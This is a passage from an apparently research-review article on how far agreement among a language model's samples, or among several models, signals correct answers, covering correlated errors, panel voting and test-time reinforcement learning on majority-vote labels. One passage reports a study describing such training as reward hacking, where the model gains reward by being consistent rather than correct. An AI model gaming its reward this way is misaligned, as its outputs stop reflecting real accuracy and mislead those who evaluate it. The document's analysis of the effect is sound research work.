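v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent models it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models whose average would vary as much as the panel's does:

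effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 15 models and r = 0.5, both chosen as an illustration, this is 15/8, or about 1.9. Using 150 models only raises it to 1.99, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. With r = 0.1, 15 models would count as 6.25. Finding models that make different errors therefore raises the count far more than adding models that make similar ones.

Putting 1.9 into Bayes' rule as though the panel were two independent models would be a mistake, because the formula matches only the variance of an average. Panels with the same r can differ greatly in how often every model is wrong. If 15 models, each right 70% of the time, all copy a single answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, their pairwise correlation is 0.5 and all 15 are wrong on about 15% of questions. In another hypothetical panel with the same accuracy and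 correlation, the models answer each question independently, but the questions vary smoothly in difficulty from nearly hopeless to nearly trivial, and all 15 are wrong on about 5% of them. Fifteen fully independent models with the same accuracy would all be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

The formula also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Two models that both fail an AIME problem will often give different numbers, and then their failure produces no agreement. Liu's model of a panel includes this. It uses the average accuracy a, the pairwise error correlation ρ (the r of the formula above), and the probability s that a model which errs chooses the one wrong answer that attracts the others. Question difficulty varies as in the second imaginary panel. The probability that all M models agree on the same wrong answer is then

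s^M × [the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)], where k = 1/ρ − 1.

As another example, suppose four models have a = 0.6, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.8. They are all right on 37% of questions and all wrong on 19%, including 7.8% where they all choose the same wrong answer. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 83% of the time. With the same accuracy but independent errors, it would be right about 93% of the time.

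On seven benchmarks, Liu measured the three quantities and used them to predict how often the panel's most common answer would be right. The predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, where Liu predicted 53% and the result was 43%. The share of questions on which all four models agreed on a wrong answer varied widely by subject, from zero on AIME to 14% on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test based on MMLU.

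### When unanimity counts against an answer

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more agreement can not only fail to raise confidence but also lower it, if there is a small chance of a fault that affects every observation at once.

Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test comes back positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the substance the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five tests, all positive, the probability that the pot is British is about 95%. After twenty, all positive, it falls to about 62%, and with more positive results it approaches 50%. An ordinary British pot would probably have tested negative several times in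 twenty tests, so the pot most likely came from one of those workshops, and the test can't distinguish their British pots from their Italian ones.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. They estimate from an experiment with eyewitnesses that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect and falls to about 59% when ten do. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to condemn.

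The effect occurs only if the fault acts on all the votes together and produces agreement more reliably than the honest process does. In the line-up, the 90% rate under the fault is well above the 52% rate for honest witnesses. If honest witnesses recognised a guilty suspect 99% of the time, ten identifications out of ten would be unremarkable.

A memorised key or a faulty scoring program affects every sample of an item, and it can produce more agreement than honest work does, depending on how hard the question is. Fifty matching answers to an easy sum are not suspicious. But gpt-4.1's agreement rate averaged 0.46 on AIME, so fifty matching answers to a hard problem there would need an explanation.

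Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has memorised the answers to 5% of a set of hard problems. It gives the correct answer in 99% of samples when it has memorised it, and in 60% when it works the problem out. Ten correct answers out of ten then raise the probability of memorisation from 5% to about 89%. The answer is certainly right in this example, because it matches a sound key, but the probability that the model solved the problem has fallen. Agreement can be evidence that the answer is right and also that the model didn't solve the problem, so a tester has to be clear about which is in doubt.

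The 89% figure assumes that the model finds every unmemorised problem equally hard, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that it can reliably solve 10% of the problems, reaching the right answer in 99% of samples, and gets the other unmemorised problems, 85% of the total, right in 60% of samples as before. The probability of memorisation after ten matching answers then falls to about 32%, because agreement is weaker evidence of memorisation when the model can often reach it by solving the problem.

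The level to which confidence in the answer falls also depends on the fault. If 80% of the doctored pots were British, the probability in the first example would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If a model has memorised an answer from a web page, the probability settles at the accuracy of the page. If a scoring program records every reply on a four-option test as "A", it settles at roughly 25%, however many samples agree.

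### What has to be measured first

The calculation that gave 82% used three numbers: how often the modal answer is right, how often the samples are unanimous when it is right, and how often they are unanimous when it is wrong. A tester has to estimate these from similar questions with trustworthy answers, because agreement on the question at hand can't provide any of them. The tester also has to sample the model on those questions with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples.

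The calibration questions have to be similar to the ones being judged. If the model's most common answer is right on 30% of questions instead of 70%, and 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are still unanimous, a unanimous answer is right only 46% of the time. A calibration on school mathematics would therefore be badly misleading for research mathematics, even if the model's behavior were otherwise identical.

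There also have to be enough questions, and the number of wrong answers is usually the limit. In the earlier illustration, 100 questions include 30 wrong modal answers, 12 of them unanimous. With so few, the true rate of unanimity among wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%. The probability that a unanimous answer is right would then be about 89% at the lowest rate and 76% at the highest.

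A full calibration would use every level of agreement, not only unanimity. One measure of how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 if agreement carries no information and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found values between 0.61 and 0.85.

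For a panel of models, the tester also needs each model's accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. Liu's results suggest measuring these separately for each subject. Counting the models on the panel, or the companies that made them, can't replace these measurements.

To judge whether the model solved the problem, the tester also needs to know how often items of this kind have a leaked answer or a scoring fault, and how often the model is unanimous on new problems of the same difficulty, which it cannot have seen. If the model gives ten matching answers on 62% of old problems and 60% of new ones, unanimity is no reason to suspect the old ones. It would be a reason if the rate on new problems were only 5%.

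## How often agreed answers turn out to be wrong

In one study, unanimous answers were wrong less than 1% of the time, while in another, answers with high agreement were wrong about half the time. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions were for the model and whether the agreement was among one model's samples or among several models.

### One model asked fifty times

Ding's audit contains 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person took 25 questions from GPQA Diamond and 25 from AIME, then sampled 50 answers to every question under each of two conditions, such as two model sizes. The assignments overlapped, so several people often asked the same model the same question.

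Ding used a rank correlation to test whether modal answers with higher agreement rates were right more often. The correlation is 0 when agreement and correctness are unrelated, and it rises as agreement better separates right answers from wrong ones. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, so agreement always gave some information about correctness. The lowest value was for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. That combination also had the highest average agreement.

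On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement rate of at least 0.8 in 77% of entries, where an entry is one person's fifty answers to one question under one condition. The modal answer was wrong in 48% of those entries and in 52% of all GPT-4.1's GPQA entries, so we can learn little about agreement from the 48% alone. The table compares the two rates. Its last column is calculated from the others and is accurate only to within a few points.

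| Model and prompt | Wrong, all entries | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 48% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked for step-by-step working | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

For GPT-4.1, knowing that agreement was high lowers the chance of error only from 52% to 48%. Agreement was high for 83% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, so high agreement multiplies the odds of being right by only about 1.2. When a model agrees with itself on nearly everything, its agreement rate does little to distinguish one answer from another. For mini with step-by-step working, agreement was high for 73% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones. That multiplies the odds by about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 in the previous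 section's invented example.

Many of the errors recurred when different people asked the same question. For 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, everyone who asked got a confidently wrong result, defined as agreement of at least 0.8 and at most 30% of samples correct. On two questions, everyone got the same wrong answer letter, across different models and prompts.

The audit has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record model versions. Some of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make the models look worse than they were. Part of the agreement also came from the position of the options. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, recording the model versions and using one fixed prompt and twenty samples per question. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82),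 although both answered 48% of the questions correctly. The rank correlation was again lower for GPT-4.1, but 48 questions are too few to establish that difference.

Ding also tested three later models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each and no control over the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest the pattern isn't limited to one company's models.

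Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, a rule that stopped once a consensus had formed needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule reduced sampling whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. They took a model's greedy answer and then drew fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

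They applied this to nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot expose, therefore made up a bigger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. They scored how well each method separated errors from right answers using the previous section's measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, since an answer that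 never varies cannot look more varied than a right one.

Another kind of detector, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gives a more informative result because it doesn't use variation between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, its score fell from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding activations from a second model that processed the same answer raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

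In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often a majority vote is less accurate than a single sample. He tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with 64 samples per question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

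Voting can modestly raise the average score while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. If the right answer comes up in 20% of samples and a wrong one is the most common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

Bahuguna also sorted the questions by agreement rate. Qwen's modal answer was right on 52.5% of the questions with agreement of at least 0.75, and on 28% to 34% of those with lower agreement. For Llama, high agreement was not a useful sign of a correct answer. Its modal answer was right on 28.6% of the questions in the top group, compared with 30% and 33% in the lower two. However, the top group had only 35 questions, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

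How often agreed answers are wrong depends heavily on how often the model is right overall. Bahuguna describes a study by a different Zhang and co-authors (2026), in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning and measured how consistent the answers were. Of the errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8. That is not far from the result for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where about 71% of the wrong modal answers had agreement of at least 0.8.

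But if a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and 60% of those errors are consistent, it gives only 6 consistent wrong answers. If all 90 right answers were consistent too, a consistent answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, and somewhat more often if some right answers varied. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 48% of consistent answers were wrong. A tester therefore can't judge how far to trust a consistent answer just from knowing that most errors are consistent.

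### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but they also differ from other models in training data, size and post-training, so comparing the two kinds cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used this switch to compare each model with and without reasoning.

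Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the American mathematics competitions AIME and AMC, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The prompt, temperature and scoring program stayed the same.

Because agreement tends to rise with accuracy, Althoubi looked only at the wrong samples. Suppose that n samples of a question are wrong and that n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a. Then

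collision index = (the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all wrong answers a) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. If six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It is 1 if all the wrong samples agree and 0 if they all differ. It can be computed only when at least two samples are wrong.

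| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If the switch had no effect, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons involve only two models and the same five sets of questions.

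Because the two modes get different questions wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both made at least two errors. With reasoning on, the 8B model made two or more errors on only 25 of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with it off, and those 25 may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. On the shared questions, the index rose in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.124. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such questions, too few to use.

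A fixed preference for certain option letters is also unlikely to explain this. The mathematics questions have no options, and the model and prompt were the same in both modes on the other two sets. Parikh's census, described earlier, found something similar where there was nothing to work out, with most models giving more conventional one-word answers when reasoning was on.

Reasoning also made errors rarer, which has the opposite effect. A vote can usually go wrong only if fewer than half the samples are right, and it almost never went wrong when most were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning cut the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right from 36.9% to 13.6%, a 2.7-fold reduction. The smallest reduction was on GPQA with the 8B model, from 47.0% to 33.9%.

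The two effects roughly cancel, so voting helps reasoning models about as much as it helps others. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four others, counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score in both groups.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to be unanimous and still reduce the total number of unanimous wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without reasoning gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and is unanimous on 6 of those. With reasoning, it gets 10 wrong and is unanimous on 4. The share of wrong answers that are unanimous rises from 20% to 40%, but the number of unanimous wrong answers falls from 6 to 4. The same trade-off may explain why step-by-step working lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28% in Ding's audit.

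A model's confidence may not help a tester pick out a wrong consensus. Althoubi weighted each vote by confidence, using seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations improved significantly on a plain majority vote, mainly because the weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In Bahuguna's data, Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen letter a probability close to 1 even in samples that contradicted its own majority answer. The median odds in favour of that letter over the next most likely one were at least 780 million to one. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement did slightly better than GPT-4.1 mini's own confidence ratings, though the difference could be due to chance.

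### Settled answers and placeholders

All of these samples were complete replies. Some systems save time by interrupting a reasoning model as it works, prompting it for its current answer, and stopping once several answers in a row match. These answers come from one unfinished chain of thought, so they are not separate attempts at the problem. They may agree only because the model hasn't yet reached the step that would change its answer.

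In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answer is wrong. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, complete 1,500 chains of thought on MATH-500 problems, then asked it for a final answer from every 64th token of each chain. In 1,477 of the chains, three answers in a row matched at some stage. The first answer to repeat this way was right only 50.5% of the time, whereas the completed chains were right 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

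Mo and colleagues tested whether a model's early answers were already settled. They asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same point in the text. The two wordings drew different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the last third. Early answers therefore depended partly on how the request was worded.

Two people also classified 134 cases in which the repeated answers agreed and were wrong. In 56.7% the model had not yet converged on an answer, and in another 18.7% the format of the request had produced the error. In the remaining 24.6% the model had settled on a wrong answer. These cases come from one model, one benchmark and chains cut off at 3,072 tokens, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

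Agreement was more reliable at the end of a chain. When all the requests agreed, the answer was right 97.8% of the time. When only the last five had to agree, it was right 90.4% of the time, no better than for completed chains in general.

In ordinary testing too, a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly may be a placeholder rather than a settled answer, because a tight limit on reply length can force the model to answer before it has finished. If the replies stop agreeing when the model is allowed to write more or is asked for the answer differently, the shared answer was probably a placeholder, whereas a settled wrong answer would stay the same under both changes.

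### Two models with the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures this for pairs of models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

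Some unexpected pairs of models nearly always agreed. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.9% of those they picked the same wrong option, though neither company had announced a connection between the models.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models in general did too. On HELM, the fitted figures imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Replacing two weak models on a panel with two strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

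Models may agree on wrong answers for reasons other than having learned the same misconceptions. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting, and a tempting option would attract even quite different models, producing more agreement than random choice would. Faulty answer keys could also produce the pattern. If the key is wrong, every model that solves the problem is marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's recorded errors as it improves.

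Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on a small set of questions, using a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of the same 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected under that baseline. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, while its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been chance. All four models missed six of the questions. On one of those six, every model answered D but the answer key listed B, which could be a shared mistake or a mistake in the key.

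Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it includes questions that the larger model got right, whereas the HELM figure covers only questions that both models missed. Their questions also asked for free text, so two wrong answers were less likely to match. A tester who wants to know how often a second model would expose an error needs a figure like Tan and colleagues', because the HELM figure measures how often two wrong models will look like independent confirmation.

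### When a panel of models helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 87% can't show how much the models have in common without a baseline. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it must be 100% whenever only one model fails. With two failing models, it would average 67% even if they chose at random. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair or flawed. A few depended on a document the models never received, and one included an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

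Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with. The vote scored almost ten points above the fifteen models' average of about 0.75, and only four models beat it. The paper concludes that voting does not help, but using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead requires knowing that it is the best model, which usually takes an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively knew the answers. But if fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% figure does not show that they knew the answers.

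Liu's panel of four models chose correct solutions more often than four trained verifiers, separate models that read a solution and score how likely it is to be right. The panel and the verifiers chose among the same twelve solutions. On MATH-500, the panel was right 96.6% of the time and the verifiers between 92.8% and 95.6%. On GPQA, the panel was right 35.9% of the time and the verifiers between 26.8% and 32.3%. On each benchmark, the panel was significantly better than three of the verifiers, but its lead over the fourth could be due to chance. The panel needed no training, though it had to solve each problem four times.

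On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and their shared answer was right on 99.5% of those. Unanimous answers were less reliable on the science questions in GPQA, where 76.9% were right, and the general knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro, where 70.2% were. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of all GPQA questions, so unanimity still multiplied the odds of being right by almost six. High agreement among GPT-4.1's own samples multiplied them by 1.2. The panel's figure is imprecise because Liu's numbers imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 GPQA questions and right on 20 of them.

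The models' errors on GPQA overlapped most when all the models applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Liu also found that errors were correlated even between models from different developers, at 0.47, compared with 0.52 between models of one family and 0.68 between repeated samples of one model.

For code, Liu's method counts two programs as agreeing if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, programs passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time when the whole panel agreed and 52.9% of the time when it split.

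The Colombian result and Liu's are compatible. Liu notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal, and the fifteen models tested on Colombian law scored from 0.577 to 0.905. Liu found that voting compared favourably with trained verifiers and with repeated samples of one model, whereas the Colombian study compared it with the best of fifteen models. The kind of question probably also contributed to the difference, because wrong answers to a four-option question are far more likely to match than wrong numerical answers.

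However, Liu's GPQA scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-235B's majority vote was right on only 33.3% of the questions. In Althoubi's experiment, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, got at least half its samples right on 66% of the same set. In Ding's check, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's panel, was right on 63% of 48 GPQA questions. Different prompts, limits on reply length or scoring methods might explain the gap. The panel's advantage on GPQA might look different if the same models scored as well as they did elsewhere. This is less of a concern for the MATH-500 result because every method there scored above 92%.

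## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself

Agreement can also be a training target. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a program compares each answer with a key and rewards the correct ones. If there is no key, the answer the model gives most often can replace it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions without their answers.

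### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program finds the modal answer and treats it as the correct one. This stand-in for the key is called a pseudo-label.
3. Each sample that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other sample gets 0. To save computation, only 32 of the 64 samples go on to the next step.
4. An optimiser changes the model's weights so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.

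The updated model then answers again, and its new answers produce a new label. Zuo and colleagues used an optimiser called GRPO, which compares each sample's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes a sample more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If every sample gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

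The table gives the main results as the percentage of single samples that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
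| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics were large and carried over to benchmarks the model had not trained on. On AMC, single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 points. This is possible because the labels change as the model improves.

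Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish and state answers it could already reach, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest, so difficulty was evidently not its main problem. Its replies on the easiest level averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624.

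### Ten samples and the lucky hit

The effect of a wrong label depends on how the other answers are spread. The table shows two invented rounds of ten samples each, and the most common answer is wrong in both.

| | Errors cluster | Errors scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with the modal wrong answer | 4 | 2 |
| Correct samples | 3 | 1 |
| Samples with other wrong answers, all different | 3 | 7 |
| Samples that get the right reward | 3 | 7 |
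| Advantage of the modal wrong answer | +1.22 | +2.00 |
| Advantage of every other sample | −0.82 | −0.50 |

In the first round, the four wrong samples get a reward and the three correct samples get none, which is the reverse of what should happen. Only the three scattered answers get the right reward, which is zero. The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely, so the wrong answer will probably win the next vote by a wider margin.

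In the second round, seven samples get the right reward because they match neither the wrong label nor the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues add that reinforcement learning tolerates some noise in its rewards.

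The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model was right in about 13% of its samples. A program that gave every sample zero would have been accurate about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. On a question with a wrong label, giving no rewards is always more accurate than voting, because the vote rewards at least one wrong sample. In the second round above, the wrong modal answer is still the only one that gains.

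Scattered errors do limit the damage, because the correct answer loses less ground than in the first round. But the model can learn which answers are correct only from the questions where the vote is right, and must then apply what it learns to the others. Wang and colleagues' analysis of majority-vote training also cites work by Shao and co-authors in which models improved even with spurious rewards, so an improved score is weak evidence that the labels were good.

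Lucky hits should also be rarer on multiple-choice questions, because a question with four options has only three possible wrong answers. That may be one reason the gains on GPQA were so small, although most of the models also started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Agreement that outruns accuracy

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rose sharply with difficulty across three mathematics benchmarks. The 37% label accuracy on AIME means that 63% of the labels were wrong at the start. Zuo and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level of MATH-500 separately, its score rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

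Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority-vote labels and once with the true answers. The model's agreement with itself rose much faster with majority-vote labels and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time. The final scores were 22.1% with majority-vote labels and 62.7% with true answers. Yang and colleagues reject the lucky-hit reading and describe the result as reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward by being consistent, whether or not it is correct.

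Zuo and colleagues had found that training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on true labels, but they tested this with a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the easier MATH-500. The 62.7% may also be inflated, because a model rewarded for the true answers to 30 questions can memorise some of them. Still, if the samples agree almost completely and only 22% are correct, the model must have settled on a wrong answer to most of the questions.

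### How correct answers disappear

A model's average score can rise while the model loses the ability to answer some questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore followed individual questions through training. They classed a question as "degraded" if at least half its sampled answers were correct at first and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as "learned" if the share rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of questions degraded and 0.7% were learned.

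On questions the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer often had substantial support early in training. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, it received about 58% of the votes on these questions at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the share of questions whose most common answer changes from one step to the next. While the flip rate was high, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples, and after it collapsed they made up 3.3%. Few of the questions that degraded later recovered.

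These results need some caution. Lin and colleagues selected the questions by their final results, which partly explains the decline in correct answers within that group. The categories are also lopsided, because a question that improves from 30% to 90% correct counts as "marginal stable" rather than learned. By the paper's percentages, nearly four-fifths of the degraded cases come from Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, where 53.8% of questions degraded, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark.

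The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 points on average, which should have lowered the model's overall accuracy by about 34 points. The other categories contain too few gains to offset that, yet the model's reported score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The higher score may come from an earlier, better version of the model than the one used to classify the questions.

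Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on these categories. They drew 32 samples per question from trained models and measured the share of questions with at least one correct sample. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, this share was 67.0% after training on votes and 91.6% after training on true answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the shares were nearly equal, at 93.0% and 93.2%. Training on votes can therefore leave a model with a correct sample on far fewer questions than training on true answers would, but this doesn't happen with every model.

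*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which covers self-generated rewards more generally, also reports that training succeeds at first and then collapses. It finds that small datasets prevent the collapse and that wrong majority votes can still improve reasoning.

### A wrong favourite or an unlucky sample

Drawing more samples can correct a majority that is wrong by chance, but not one that is wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong. For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.30, and no other answer appears more than once. The wrong answer beats the correct one in about 35% of votes with ten samples, 28% with 64 and 2% with 1,000.

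If a wrong answer wins an early vote by chance during training, the update makes that answer more probable. After a few such rounds, it may be the model's most probable answer.

Wang and colleagues designed a training method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They don't claim that it corrects a leading answer that is wrong, which would generally take outside information. A related method, from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), gives positive rewards only when the consensus is strong and uses negative rewards to discourage unlikely answers. A strict threshold excludes close votes, but a strong consensus on a wrong answer would still pass it.

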